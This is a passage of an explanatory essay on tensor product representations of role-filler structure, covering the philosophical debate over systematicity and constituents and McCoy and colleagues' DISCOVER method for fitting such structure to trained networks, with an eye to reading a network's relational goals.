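We can also start from a filler and ask for its role, which may be the more natural question about an AI system's goals. The vector (−0.2, 0.6) has an inner product of 1 with *model* and 0 with *user*. Multiplying the first row of the grid by −0.2 and the second by 0.6, then adding the results, gives (1, 0), the agent role, for "the model protects the user" and (1, 1), the patient role, for "the user protects the model". If the model were protecting itself, it would fill both roles, and the result would be the sum of the two role vectors, (2, 1).

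### Roles that overlap

Computing unbinding vectors takes some work, and a simpler method is to multiply T by the role vector itself. Smolensky shows that this gives the right filler, apart from its overall size, if the role vectors are perpendicular to one another. Otherwise the other fillers intrude. When we try to read role i, the filler of role j appears with a weight, relative to the correct filler, of

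(rⱼ · rᵢ) / (rᵢ · rᵢ).

In the example, the agent's role vector is (1, 0), and multiplying by it returns the first column, (4, 3). The intrusion is 1, so *user* appears as strongly as *model*. A reader who looked for the agent "in the agent direction" would find a bag of concepts, even though the representation records the roles perfectly. For the patient, the same method gives (7, 4), which is twice *user* plus once *model*, so the intrusion is one half.

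The problem is more serious with dependent roles. Suppose we represent "the model protects the user from the auditor" and give the threat the role vector (2, 1), the sum of the agent's and the patient's. Unbinding the agent now gives *model* plus *auditor*, and unbinding the patient gives *user* plus *auditor*. Worse, *auditor* as the threat has the same grid as *auditor* as both agent and patient, so "the auditor is a threat" and "the auditor protects itself" are indistinguishable.

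In general, if c₁r₁ + … + cₙrₙ = 0 for weights that are not all zero, we can add cᵢg to each filler fᵢ, for any vector g, and T will stay the same. So if the fillers can be any vectors, no reader, linear or nonlinear, can recover them from T. But real fillers usually come from a limited vocabulary, and most of the altered fillers will not be in it. This helps explain why, as McCoy and colleagues note, unbinding can still be highly accurate when the roles are not independent.

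Perfect independence limits the number of roles to the number of dimensions in the role vectors. If we accept some error, we can have many more. Smolensky considers role vectors of length 1 that point in random directions in N dimensions. The expected size of the intrusion of one role into another is

√(2 / (π(N − 1))),

or about 8 per cent for N = 100. After about 13 bindings, the intrusions together would be as large as the correct filler. With 10,000 dimensions, that would happen after about 126 bindings. The estimate is pessimistic because it adds up the sizes of the errors, while in practice some are positive and some negative and they partly cancel. He calls this behaviour graceful saturation. A scheme with four separate groups of units holds four fillers perfectly and has no place for a fifth, whereas a tensor product representation takes in the fifth and makes all five a little harder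 to read.

Overlap can also be useful. If two roles have similar vectors, what a network learns about a filler in one role will partly carry over to the other, just as Hinton's network transferred facts from chimpanzees to gorillas. A trained network might therefore have role vectors that are far from perpendicular, so the agent's role vector may not work as its own unbinding vector.

### Several propositions at once

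A tensor product representation with only agent and patient roles fails on Fodor and Pylyshyn's example "John loves Mary and Bill hates Sally", as did the scheme with a separate feature for each pairing of a concept and a role. Each role has two fillers, and exchanging Mary and Sally leaves the set of pairings unchanged, so both sentences get the same representation even when the role vectors are independent.

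Smolensky's solution is to give the roles an internal structure. Some earlier models had used roles such as *agent of loving*, whose vector is itself the outer product of a vector for the verb and a vector for the agent role. This handles the sentence about loving and hating, but fails if both verbs are the same. A more thorough version takes the outer product of all three participants in a relation, so that "the model protects the user" becomes

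protects ⊗ model ⊗ user.

The result is a three-dimensional block of numbers, and the order of the factors records who protects whom. Now suppose that the model protects the user and the auditor protects the engineer. If we exchange the user and the engineer, the sum changes by

protects ⊗ (model − auditor) ⊗ (user − engineer),

which is zero only if two of the participants have the same vector or *protects* has the zero vector. The scheme needs no separately learned feature for *agent of a protecting of the user*, because it computes the pattern from vectors that it uses in other sentences.

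A similar confusion can arise in a transformer. Schlag and colleagues compare the expressions (a/b)/(c/d) and (a/d)/(c/b) in a simplified transformer that has only attention. In the first expression, the position of *a* retrieves information about *b* and adds it to its own vector, and the position of *c* does the same with *d*. If a later layer adds the two results, the sum is the same for both expressions, because it contains *a*, *b*, *c* and *d* but not how they were paired. To avoid this, Schlag and colleagues bind whatever a position retrieves to a role vector that the position generates. An ordinary transformer also has nonlinear layers between the attention layers, which could mark the pairs before they are added, so they have shown this weakness only for attention without those layers.

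### Propositions inside propositions

Some goals contain other propositions. In "the model wants the auditor to protect the user", the model is the agent of the wanting, and a whole proposition fills the role of its content. Recursive binding treats the tensor for the inner proposition as a filler:

T = model ⊗ agent + (auditor ⊗ agent + user ⊗ patient) ⊗ content.

Multiplying out the bracket gives

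T = model ⊗ agent + auditor ⊗ agent ⊗ content + user ⊗ patient ⊗ content.

A reader can unbind *content* to obtain the inner proposition, then unbind *agent* to obtain *auditor*. Unbinding *agent* at the outer level gives *model* instead. The auditor's role is a path through the structure, "agent of the content", and the same two unbinding vectors work however deeply the proposition is nested.

The first term of T is a grid and the other two are three-dimensional blocks, so we cannot add the grid to the blocks entry by entry. One solution is to add the two blocks together and store the result beside the grid. *Geometric representations for minimalist grammars* (2011) does this in a Fock space, which has a separate compartment for tensors of each order, to represent the trees that linguists use to describe sentences. It builds the trees from just three role vectors, for a mother node, a left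 daughter and a right daughter.

Every position in a tree can receive a role in this way. In *Terminating Differentiable Tree Experts* (2024), as in Smolensky's work, the path from the root to a position identifies its role, such as "left branch of the right branch". Smolensky proved that one fixed linear operation extracts the vector for the left branch from the vector for any such tree, and another extracts the vector for the right branch. Building a tree from two branches is also linear. A network could also check in a single step whether *user* occurs anywhere in a tree by unbinding with that filler, which gives the sum of all the roles that *user* fills, or zero if it fills none.

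### How the dimensions multiply

The price of recursive binding is size. If a filler vector has 100 numbers and a role vector has 10, a single binding has 100 × 10 = 1,000 numbers. Binding the result to another role gives 10,000, and each further level multiplies the count by 10 again:

| Levels of binding | Calculation | Numbers needed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100 × 10 | 1,000 |
| 2 | 100 × 10² | 10,000 |
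| 3 | 100 × 10³ | 100,000 |
| 4 | 100 × 10⁴ | 1,000,000 |
| 5 | 100 × 10⁵ | 10,000,000 |

A structure with fillers at every level needs all five compartments, which hold about 11 million numbers in total. According to *How to Build Marcus's Algebraic Mind* (2026), the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus also estimated that five levels of embedding would need about ten million units, and judged the scheme "not impossible but not terribly plausible either". The residual streams of large language models have at most tens of thousands of dimensions.

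The count depends heavily on the length of the role vectors. The role vectors for agent, patient and content need only three dimensions to be linearly independent. At that length, five levels need 100 × 3⁵ = 24,300 numbers for the deepest compartment and 36,300 for all five. "The model wants the auditor to protect the user" has only two levels and needs 300 + 900 = 1,200. So size doesn't prevent tensor products from representing simple relational goals, although a residual stream also has to hold much other information.

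Growth is still exponential with shorter role vectors. A tree with two branches at every node has 2ᵏ positions at depth k, and unbinding them all exactly requires 2ᵏ independent role vectors. Smolensky acknowledged the "potentially prohibitive growth" in the number of units and suggested studying what happens when a network discards some of them. Schlag and colleagues keep only the diagonal of each grid, which is one of several ways to bind vectors without making them longer.

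### A change of coordinates

In the worked example, anyone who knows the scheme can find the patient by looking at the second column. A trained network has no reason to arrange its activations so conveniently. McCoy and colleagues therefore use *linearly transformed* tensor product representations, in which the network's vector is

h = W(f₁ ⊗ r₁ + … + fₙ ⊗ rₙ) + b.

In this formula, the tensor is one long list of numbers. The matrix W stretches, rotates or otherwise mixes these numbers, and b shifts the result by a fixed amount.

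If we write out the columns one after the other, "the model protects the user" is (4, 3, 3, 1) and the reverse is (4, 3, 1, 2). Now replace each list (x₁, x₂, x₃, x₄) with

(x₁ + x₃, x₂ + x₄, x₁ − x₄, x₂ + x₃).

The two sentences become (7, 4, 3, 6) and (5, 5, 2, 4). Neither list contains (1, 2) for *model* or (3, 1) for *user*, and the two lists no longer have the bag of concepts, (4, 3), in common. Yet a reader who calls the new numbers z₁ to z₄ can obtain the agent from

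(z₂ + z₃ − z₄, z₃ + z₄ − z₁).

This gives (1, 2) for the first sentence and (3, 1) for the second. It also works for "the auditor protects the model", which becomes (4, 6, 1, 5) and gives (2, 2), even if the reader has never seen a sentence about the auditor.

The general method is to subtract b, undo W and then unbind. Apart from subtracting b, these steps are linear, so we can combine them into a single linear reader. Zhang and McCoy use this to derive a linear probe from a tensor product representation. Their probe recovers the vector for a role's filler and compares it with a table of known fillers. If a network uses such a representation, the probes for agent and patient can share the table and the inverse of W, and differ only in the unbinding vector.

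The network's next layer can undo W, just as it could undo sums and differences. Smolensky observed that a linear change from a local to a distributed code doesn't alter the behaviour of a network whose units only compute weighted sums. The two versions would still respond differently to damage and might learn different things. Nonlinear units break the equivalence. For example, a unit that ignores negative inputs behaves differently before and after a rotation.

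The method also assumes that W can be undone. If W discarded the second column of the original grid, both sentences would become (4, 3) and no reader could tell them apart. Zhang and McCoy fitted tensors with 64 × 64 = 4,096 entries to the 256 units of a small recurrent network, and a matrix that turns 4,096 numbers into 256 has no inverse. They used an approximate inverse that limits the influence of directions that W almost erases. They found that it often recovered the tensor well enough, though they had no principled explanation for this.

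Zhang and McCoy's sequences had six positions and twenty possible numbers, giving 120 pairings, plus two for the start and end markers. Every tensor was a sum of some of these, so all the tensors lay in a space of at most 122 dimensions. A space of that size can fit into 256 units without loss, though this does not guarantee that W preserved it. They also chose the settings of their approximate inverse by comparing its output with tensors built from known inputs. Someone reading a network's goals would likewise need examples for which they already knew who filled which role.

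## Does a distributed vector have parts?

A tensor product records who protects whom, and a later layer can recover the answer exactly. Fodor and McLaughlin, in *Connectionism and the Problem of Systematicity* (1990, reprinted in 1991), argued that this is not enough, because the vector doesn't have the right kind of parts. Their reasoning runs as follows:

1. To explain systematicity, a theory needs mental processes that respond to the constituents of a representation.
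2. A constituent can affect a process only if it is present whenever the complex representation is present.
3. When a network adds up its role-filler pairs, the separate constituents are no longer present.
4. So no process in the network can respond to them, and tensor products do not explain systematicity.

On the classical view, an expression's constituents must be physically present in it. Aydede (1997), in *Language of Thought*, quotes the stipulation that one expression is a classical constituent of another only if it occurs whenever the other does. For example, nobody can write "Jack loves Jill" without writing "Jill". Guarini (1996), in *Tensor Products and Split-Level Architecture*, contrasts this sentence with a vector of thirteen ones and zeros that represents the same fact but need not contain the vector for Jill.

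Most of their opponents accept that systematicity requires processes that respond to structure, and that a superposed vector doesn't contain its constituents in this strict sense. The vector for *user*, (3, 1), was the second column of the grid for "the model protects the user" only because of the role vectors chosen, and the change of coordinates removed it. The dispute is mainly about whether a constituent has to be present to have effects.

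### Recovering parts and containing them

Fodor and McLaughlin accuse Smolensky of confusing a representation that *has* constituent structure with one that *represents* such structure. The phrase "the first line of the Iliad" represents a line of verse but doesn't contain it, and a tensor product might likewise represent a sentence without containing it. Aydede finds them ambivalent, because elsewhere in the paper they seem willing to grant that tensor products have constituents "in an extended sense".

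The philosopher Tim van Gelder made the extended sense precise in 1990. A representation has *concatenative* compositionality if its constituents are pieces of it, arranged side by side. *Functional* compositionality requires only general and reliable procedures for building the whole from its constituents and recovering them from it.

The logician Kurt Gödel devised a code that has functional but not concatenative compositionality. Suppose 1 stands for *model*, 2 for *user* and 3 for *protects*, and these numbers become the exponents of successive primes. "The model protects the user" is then 2¹ × 3³ × 5² = 1350, and "the user protects the model" is 2² × 3³ × 5¹ = 540. Factorising 1350 recovers the words in order, although no digit of 1350 stands for the user.

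Van Gelder concluded that networks could have compositional representations without having a language of thought, the system of mental symbols that Fodor's theory requires. Lormand (1991), in *Connectionist Languages of Thought*, agrees that these representations contain no symbols as parts, but asks how a system could reason with them. He imagines tiny clerks who write mental sentences on blackboards and replace each sentence with an abbreviation when the boards fill up. To draw a conclusion, they must write the sentence out again, so their reasoning still depends on symbols with parts. If they tried to reason with the abbreviations instead, they would need a separate rule for each one. For example, learning to look for the cup when they want the coffee in it would not teach them to look for the bag when they want the tea in it.

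This is a fair description of Gödel's code. To make two participants swap places, you multiply the number by a quantity that depends on who they are, and you can't find out who they are without factorising the number. If every functional code worked this way, Fodor and McLaughlin would be right in practice, because a process would have to make the constituents present before it could use them.

### Using structure without unpacking it

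The philosopher David Chalmers tested this in an experiment published in 1990, which he summarises in *Connectionism and compositionality* (1993). He trained a network to turn the compressed form of an active sentence into the compressed form of its passive version.

Chalmers used 125 active sentences such as "John loves Michael", with five possible words in each of three slots, and their 125 passive counterparts. A first network learned to encode these sentences. Its input and output layers each had 39 units, enough for three words of 13 units each, and its middle layer had 13. Since the network had to reproduce its input as its output, the 13 middle units had to hold enough information to reconstruct all three words. Chalmers could then feed the resulting pattern back in as if it were a single word, and so encode a whole sentence, with its phrases, in 13 units. Jordan Pollack designed this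 kind of network, which is called a recursive auto-associative memory.

A second network, with three layers of 13 units, learned from 75 pairs to convert the code for an active sentence into the code for its passive. Chalmers then gave it the codes for the 50 remaining active sentences and used the first network to decode its output. All 50 were decoded as the correct passive. Conversion from passive to active worked equally well.

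Chalmers concluded that the second network used the structure of the sentences without extracting their words. Its middle layer had no room for three separate 13-unit words, though the network might have unpacked them into a more compact form. The test was also fairly easy. The encoder had trained on all 250 sentences, so only the conversion was new. Each name had appeared about 15 times as subject and 15 times as object in the 75 active training sentences, which makes this a test of weak systematicity in Hadley's sense. Chalmers says that the experiment is not a realistic model of learning, because people don't need to hear more than half of all possible sentences to learn the passive. But memorising the 75 training pairs would not have enabled the network to get the other 50 right.

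For tensor products, algebra can establish the same conclusion without an experiment. Take the code in which "the model protects the user" is (7, 4, 3, 6), and call its numbers z₁ to z₄. To exchange the agent and the patient, replace them with

(z₁ + 3z₂ + 3z₃ − 3z₄) / 2,

(−3z₁ + z₂ + 3z₃ + 3z₄) / 2,

(3z₁ + z₂ − z₃ − 3z₄) / 2,

(−z₁ + 3z₂ + 3z₃ − z₄) / 2.

The result is (5, 5, 2, 4), the code for "the user protects the model". The same four sums turn (4, 6, 1, 5), the code for "the auditor protects the model", into (5, 6, 1, 6), the code for "the model protects the auditor". The sums work for any two participants, and one layer of four units can compute them. The network never holds a separate vector for the model, the user or the auditor. So a process can respond systematically to who fills which role even though the fillers are not present in Fodor and McLaughlin's sense.

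They could reply that whatever the process responds to deserves to be called a constituent. Lormand discusses a drinks machine, invented by the philosopher Martin Davies, that takes four kinds of coin. Round coins produce coffee and square ones tea, while red coins add milk and blue ones do not, so a red, round coin produces coffee with milk. The coin's redness makes the machine add milk, but it isn't a piece of the coin in the way that "Jill" is a piece of "Jack loves Jill". In much the same way, the weighted sum that gives the agent in a tensor product is a property of the whole vector.

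Lormand refuses to count such properties as constituents. If they counted, any machine that was systematic for a reason would have a language of thought almost by definition, and Fodor's theory would lose its content. He therefore requires constituents to have their own place in space or time. But the argument against Smolensky needs both this strict sense of "constituent" and a looser one. It excludes tensor products only if constituents must be separate pieces, and the four sums above show that a process can respond to structure without such pieces. Counting properties of the whole as constituents would make it plausible that only constituents can have effects, but tensor products have constituents in that sense.

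### Which decomposition?

Fodor and McLaughlin had a stronger objection. "Jack loves Jill" divides into three words, but a vector can be written as a sum in endlessly many ways, and nothing in the vector marks one of them as correct. The grid for "the model protects the user" was the sum of *model* bound to (1, 0) and *user* bound to (1, 1). With the auditor's vector, (2, 2), we can also write it as

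```
auditor ⊗ (2.5, 2.5)     model ⊗ (−1, −2)        T
     5  5                    −1  −2            4  3
     5  5           +        −2  −4      =     3  1
```

Someone who used these role vectors would report a relation between the auditor and the model, although the sentence never mentions an auditor.

Guarini answers that sentences have the same problem. We could cut "Jack loves Jill" into "Ja", "cklov" and "esJill". A classical machine divides it at the spaces only because its mechanism treats spaces as boundaries. In the same way, the wiring of a tensor product network determines how it takes a vector apart.

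In the example, suppose that later units unbind the agent with (1, −1) and the patient with (0, 1). The agent's role vector must then be (1, 0), the only vector whose inner product is 1 with the first and 0 with the second. The patient's must be (1, 1), the only vector for which these values are reversed. The decomposition that includes the auditor is still arithmetically valid, but it doesn't describe anything the network does.

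Decomposing a vector into fillers and roles works well for a network that someone has designed. Guarini says that we know which fillers and roles went into the vector there. Nobody knows them in advance for a trained network, so a reader has to find the decomposition from evidence.

Comparing many sentences helps a great deal. Put the filler vectors into the columns of a matrix F and the role vectors into the columns of R, so that T = FRᵀ. For any invertible matrix A, we can also write

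T = (FA)(R(A⁻¹)ᵀ)ᵀ,

which replaces the old fillers and roles with new ones. If there are two roles, the new first filler is a₁₁f₁ + a₂₁f₂, a mixture of the agent and the patient unless one of the two weights is zero. With a mixture, the supposed agent would change whenever the patient changed. Now require that each new filler depend on only one participant, whoever the other may be. Then each column of A can have only one nonzero entry, so A can do no more than stretch the vectors and exchange the two roles. One vector has endless decompositions, but a systematic set of them has essentially one.

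The exchange of roles matters because a researcher cannot tell from the sentences alone which of the two roles is the agent. Someone who labelled them the wrong way round would consistently read "the model protects the user" as "the user protects the model". Labelled examples or a test of the network's behaviour can settle this. The derivation also assumes that the network uses a tensor product with two independent roles, which a researcher would still need to establish.

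Different parts of a network could also use the same vector differently. One layer might recover the agent, while another uses only the first column, which encodes who is involved but not in what role. Any claim about the vector's constituents would then have to specify which process uses them. Editing the activations can help identify that process.

### Where the symbolic description breaks down

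In Smolensky's view, symbolic descriptions are approximately true of a network. He never claimed that it contains symbols exactly as a conventional computer does. The units satisfy many soft numerical constraints at once, and the result usually looks as if the network had followed a rule. The network's exact behaviour depends on the activations, so it sometimes departs from the rule. Guarini calls this a *split-level* architecture, because the meaningful patterns are at one level and the complete account of what happens next is at a lower one.

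A change to the worked example shows how this could happen. Suppose that no unit's activation can exceed 3.5. The grids for our three sentences each contain a 4, which becomes 3.5. Unbinding the agent then gives (0.5, 2) for "the model protects the user", (2.5, 1) for "the user protects the model" and (2, 1.5) for "the auditor protects the model". Each result is slightly wrong but still closer to the correct participant's vector than to either of the others. The symbolic description still identifies the correct agent in each sentence and omits only the error.

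Lowering the limit to 3 makes two of the sentences indistinguishable to the network. "The user protects the model" had the columns (4, 3) and (1, 2), and "the auditor protects the model" had (3, 4) and (1, 2). Both now have (3, 3) and (1, 2). Unbinding the agent gives (2, 1), which is equally far from *user* and *auditor*. The activations fully explain this particular confusion, but a description in terms of users, auditors and roles gives no reason to expect it.

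Fodor and McLaughlin rejected this kind of argument. They held that chemical explanations are legitimate even if chemistry is less precise than quantum mechanics, and that psychological explanations can likewise be legitimate when there are more precise theories beneath them. That is true, but Guarini points out that a classical machine's program predicts everything the machine will do with its symbols if the hardware works perfectly. In the example with the limit of 3, by contrast, the symbolic account fails even though every unit works perfectly.

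Smolensky also thought that the meanings of constituents could be approximate. His example starts with a pattern of units for a cup with coffee and removes the units for an empty cup. The remaining units stand for things like a hot liquid, a burnt odour and contact with porcelain. The same subtraction leaves granules for a can of coffee, and beans hanging in the air for a coffee tree. Coffee therefore has a family of patterns that depend on the context, rather than a single pattern.

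Lormand objects that Smolensky is wrong to label these patterns as representations of coffee. The pattern left after subtracting the empty cup from the cup of coffee means *hot brown liquid with a burnt odour*, and so on, and could mean the same in any context. To treat the liquid, the granules and the beans as the same stuff, the network would need another symbol, which might well be a context-independent symbol for coffee. This is a good objection to the example, in which Smolensky assigned the units their meanings. It doesn't rule out that a trained network represents the user a little differently when the user is the protector than when the user is being protected. A single fixed vector for *user* would then give a slightly inaccurate reading in both roles.

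### Transformers built to run symbolic programs

Guarini's distinction gives the charge of "mere implementation" a definite meaning. A network implements a symbolic system if the symbolic account of how it develops is complete and precise. By that standard, ordinary tensor product networks with nonlinear units may not count as implementations, but some transformers that Smolensky himself helped build do.

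Earlier work by Gail Weiss, Yoav Goldberg and Eran Yahav shows how a transformer could run a symbolic program. They designed a programming language, RASP, whose operations correspond to the components of a transformer. Its program for reversing "abcde" takes two layers:

1. Every position attends equally to all five positions and averages a signal that is 1 at the first letter and 0 elsewhere. The average is 0.2, from which the layer calculates a length of 5. Subtracting each position's number and another 1 gives 4, 3, 2, 1, 0.
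2. Each position attends to the position with the number it has just calculated and copies the letter there, which produces "edcba".

Weiss and colleagues couldn't prove that real transformers would run such programs. David Lindner and others later wrote Tracr, a compiler that converts a subset of them into transformer weights and gives each variable its own subspace of the residual stream, perpendicular to the others.

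*Mechanisms of Symbol Processing for In-Context Learning in Transformer Networks* (Smolensky, Fernandez and colleagues, 2025) uses a language with richer data. Each position has a set of registers, which hold its symbol, its place in the sequence and its place in a larger structure. A program is a list of *productions*, rules with a condition and an action. The condition can compare several registers at once, and the action changes the contents of registers at particular positions. A compiler translates the productions into symbolic instructions for the attention mechanism, then into numerical weights. An accompanying tool displays the contents of every register at each position and layer, so researchers can follow the program as it runs.

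These transformers show that vectors and attention can run a symbolic program, but a compiler set their weights, so they are no evidence that training produces anything similar. The circuit that Tang and colleagues traced is better evidence that it does, though only for one small task.

Compiled transformers also cast doubt on the requirement that constituents be physically present. As in any transformer, the residual stream can be rotated without changing what the program does, as long as the surrounding matrices are adjusted to match. After the rotation, a register that had its own units is spread across many units and mixed with other registers. If a constituent needed its own units to count as physically present, the original transformer would have constituents and the rotated one would not, although both run the same symbolic program. Chalmers made a related objection to the 1988 paper.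 Its argument against distributed networks made no exception for those that implement classical machines, so it implied that even these could not be compositional, which nobody believes.

### What matters for people and what matters for reading

Fodor and McLaughlin also argued that even if a tensor product network is systematic, connectionism has to "explain how systematicity could be necessary" in human thought. In their view, Smolensky can wire a network so that it can represent "a loves b" exactly when it can represent "b loves a", but he could equally wire one that can represent "a loves b" exactly when it can represent *The Last of the Mohicans*.

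Guarini replies that this is true of networks in general but not of those built on tensor products, which use the same binding procedure regardless of who loves whom. Chalmers adds that human brains would also lose their systematicity if someone rewired them. He says a connectionist psychology must identify a property that makes networks systematic and explain how normal development reliably leads to it. By 1993 it had identified such a property but had not explained how development leads to it. Hadley doubted that any existing connectionist system would do better than Smolensky's if Fodor and McLaughlin's analysis were correct. In *On being systematically connectionist* (1994), Niklasson and van Gelder wrote that they knew of no major defender of the classical view who had conceded in print that connectionists had met the challenge.

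Someone who wants to read a particular trained network can set this argument aside, because if that network represents agents and patients systematically, it doesn't matter whether other networks with the same architecture would. They can also set aside the objection in *Tensors and compositionality in neural systems* (Martin and Doumas, 2019) that a brain could not achieve the compositionality of human thought if it bound roles to fillers by multiplication, as tensor products do. That may be true of brains, but an artificial network could still use such a code.

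A reader can also ignore the question of what counts as a language of thought, because Guarini and Aydede could agree on every number in a network and still disagree about whether it has one. Guarini denies that tensor products are a language of thought, because they don't contain their constituents. Aydede thinks they are, provided that they really support structure-sensitive processes. He compares a language of thought to a formal logic, whose rules require any two sentences to have a conjunction but don't specify how to write it. A notation has to keep different sentences distinct and allow us to recover their parts, and writing the parts side by side is only one way to do that.

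The debate over physical presence affects how a network can be monitored. If a network can exchange agent and patient in one step, there may be no layer at which the user's vector appears on its own, so a monitor would have to apply the right unbinding operation to the combined vector. The choice of decomposition is therefore the most important part of the dispute for reading a network, because a wrong choice can produce an intelligible but false report, such as one that mentions an auditor the vector doesn't represent.

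## Fitting role-filler structure to trained networks

McCoy and colleagues test proposed decompositions of a network's vectors with a method called DISCOVER ("dissecting compositionality in vector representations"). They hypothesize which fillers and roles a vector contains, fit a tensor product representation to the network's activations, and replace the original vectors with the fitted ones. If the network still gives the right answers, the hypothesis has captured what the rest of the network uses from those vectors.

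### Reversing a list

Their first example is a recurrent network that reverses lists of one to six letters, so that Q M Z becomes Z M Q. One half of the network, the encoder, packs the list into a single vector of 64 numbers. The other half, the decoder, writes the answer from this vector alone. McCoy and colleagues trained ten copies of the network, and all ten correctly reversed every list in a test set they had not seen before. The vector must therefore record which letters are in the list and where they are. The method for finding out how has four steps:

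1. Choose a *role scheme*, a hypothesis about which roles the representation uses. The letters are the fillers, and the scheme assigns a role to each of them.
2. Fit a tensor product. Every letter and every role gets a vector of 20 numbers. Adding up the outer products for a list gives a grid of 400 numbers, which a linear map turns into 64. Training adjusts the letter vectors, the role vectors and the map until the results are as close as possible to the encoder's own vectors.
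3. Give the decoder the fitted vectors instead of the encoder's, without training it any further.
4. Count how often the decoder writes the whole reversed list correctly.

The third step replaces the entire encoder, with its nonlinear units and letter-by-letter reading, with one short formula. McCoy and colleagues tried five role schemes, which treat the list Q M Z C as follows:

| Role scheme | Role of Q | Role of M | Roles in total |
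|---|---|---|---|
| Left to right | first | second | 6 |
| Right to left | fourth from the end | third from the end | 6 |
| Two-sided | first, and fourth from the end | second, and third from the end | 21 |
| Neighbours | between the start and M | between Q and Z | 729 |
| Bag of words | present | present | 1 |

With two-sided roles, the decoder was right at least 99.98 per cent of the time for all ten networks. Right-to-left roles did nearly as well, while left-to-right roles and the bag of words did badly. This makes sense because a network that reverses a list has to begin its answer with the last letter.

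The method goes back to McCoy, Linzen and colleagues (2018), in *RNNs implicitly implement tensor-product representations*, who applied it to recurrent networks that processed lists of up to six digits. They trained networks on four tasks. Copying and reversing need no explanation. Interleaving takes digits alternately from the two ends of the list, so that 4 3 6 5 1 3 becomes 4 3 3 1 6 5, and sorting puts them in ascending order. The table gives the share of lists that the decoder got right from the fitted vectors, averaged over five networks for each task:

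| Task | Left to right | Right to left | Two-sided | Neighbours | Bag of words |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copying | 87% | 11% | 99% | 28% | 0% |
| Reversing | 6% | 99% | 100% | 18% | 0% |
| Interleaving | 27% | 18% | 99% | 63% | 0% |
| Sorting | 90% | 90% | 92% | 88% | 89% |

The roles that fit best depend on the task and the architecture. Some networks in the 2018 study grouped the digits into a tree and processed them branch by branch. Roles based on tree position fitted these networks well, but roles based on linear order did not. When the researchers paired different encoders and decoders, the decoder affected which roles fitted best more than the encoder did. The encoder apparently learns to arrange the vector as the decoder needs it, so one would expect a network's roles to reflect how it uses a sentence as much as the sentence's content.

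None of the schemes fit the architecture that read the list in both directions and kept a separate half-sized vector for each direction. But that architecture got only 83 per cent of lists right on its own, so it may never have learned a reliable way to record order.

In the 2026 study, McCoy and colleagues repeated the copying, reversing and interleaving tasks with letters and four kinds of network, including transformers. A standard transformer makes the test too easy, because it has one vector for each letter and may never need to pack several letters into a single vector. They therefore also built a transformer whose decoder had access only to the vector at the first letter. With two-sided roles, average accuracy was 97.3 per cent for this transformer on the reversing task and above 99 per cent for the other eleven combinations of network and task.

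### How much a good fit proves

A tensor product can't imitate just any network. With left-to-right roles, for example, the vectors for four lists have to satisfy

(Q M Z) − (Q S) + (V S) = (V M Z).

With left-to-right roles, subtracting the vector for Q S from the vector for Q M Z removes Q from first place and adds a negative S in second. Adding the vector for V S cancels the negative S and puts V in first place, which gives the vector for V M Z. With right-to-left roles this equation fails, because Q is third from the end in Q M Z but second from the end in Q S. Each role scheme therefore predicts a different set of equations between vectors, and a nonlinear network might satisfy none of them.

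Having many roles does not guarantee a good fit. The neighbours scheme has 729 roles and therefore far more parameters than the two-sided scheme, which has 21 roles, but it fitted worse for every network that had to keep track of order.

However, a scheme that makes all the distinctions of another and adds more can never fit worse than the other. The two-sided scheme, for example, has separate roles for the first letter of a four-letter list and the first letter of a six-letter list. If the fit assigns the same vector to both roles, and does likewise for the other positions, the two-sided scheme becomes the left-to-right one. Its success therefore does not show that the network records a letter's distance from the end.

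A role scheme can fit a network even if it draws distinctions the network doesn't represent, which would matter a great deal for relational goals. Suppose a researcher used separate roles for willing and reluctant protectors. A network that recorded only who protected whom would still fit this scheme, with identical vectors for the two roles, so the fit wouldn't show that the network represented whether the protector was willing. To rule this out, the researcher would have to merge roles until the fit got worse. McCoy and colleagues leave that for future work because they wanted to find out whether any tensor product fits, not which is the simplest.

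The fit also doesn't show which binding operation the network uses. Vector symbolic architectures are a family of schemes that bind and combine vectors, mostly without making them longer. All the major ones are special cases of a tensor product followed by a linear map, so DISCOVER would fit a network that used any of them. Nor does a good fit establish that *model* bound to agent shares anything with *model* bound to patient. McCoy and colleagues test that separately by withholding some pairings from the fit.

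The fit also leaves open how the network arrives at its vectors. McCoy and colleagues do not claim that the network multiplies fillers by roles, and most networks have no component that does. They compare themselves to a biologist who describes the structure of a finished feather rather than how feathers grow. A description of the finished vector may be enough for monitoring, but predicting how the network would represent an unusual sentence would require knowing more about how it builds the vector.

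I find the most serious limitation to be the first step.

The researcher has to supply the roles, so a hypothesis that no one thinks of goes untested. In 2020, Paul Soulos, working with McCoy, Linzen and Smolensky, relaxed this requirement with a version that learns its own roles, and applied it to recurrent networks that had learned the SCAN commands. In 2026, McCoy and colleagues deliberately returned to hand-picked roles because they wanted to know how networks represent structure, which is easier to study in domains where the structure is already known. The roles in a list or a simple sentence are easy to guess, but the roles a network would use for its own goals are much less obvious.

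### Networks that keep little more than a bag

Sorting is the exception in the 2018 table. The order of the input does not affect the sorted list, and a bag of words fitted the sorting networks almost as well as any other scheme. McCoy and colleagues found much the same with letters in 2026, although two-sided roles still fitted most architectures better than the bag did, so the networks kept some trace of the order. The best scheme for each architecture reached only 87 to 98 per cent, which may mean that these networks use roles nobody has tried or have only a rough structure.

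Networks trained on real sentences resembled the sorting networks. In 2018, McCoy and colleagues examined four networks that turn a sentence into a single vector. InferSent and SPINN were trained to judge whether one sentence follows from another, SST to rate the sentiment of film reviews, and Skip-thought to predict the neighbouring sentences in a text. These networks had no decoder suitable for the test, so the researchers trained classifiers on the original vectors and counted how often the classifiers gave the same output for the original and fitted vectors.

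On the sentiment, paraphrase and similarity tasks, no scheme that recorded order or grammar beat the bag of words by more than two percentage points. Structure made more difference on the fourth task, judging whether one sentence follows from another, where tree positions raised agreement from 58 to 76 per cent for SPINN and from 49 to 67 per cent for SST. McCoy and colleagues call the improvements from structured roles "rather modest", which understates the 18-point gains on this task.

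*Tensor Product Decomposition Networks*, a short summary of this work by McCoy, Linzen and colleagues, describes all four encoders as reasonably well approximated by a bag of words. That overstates the fit for Skip-thought. On the inference task, every scheme, including the bag of words, agreed with the original encoder at most 37 per cent of the time, hardly better than guessing among the three possible answers.

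The researchers also used sentence arithmetic to look for traces of word order. Under left-to-right roles, "I see now" minus "I see" should equal "you know now" minus "you know", because both differences leave only *now* in third place. This equality does not follow from right-to-left roles. All four encoders did worst on the equations that hold only for a bag of words, so they recorded some structure, though it had little effect on most of the tasks.

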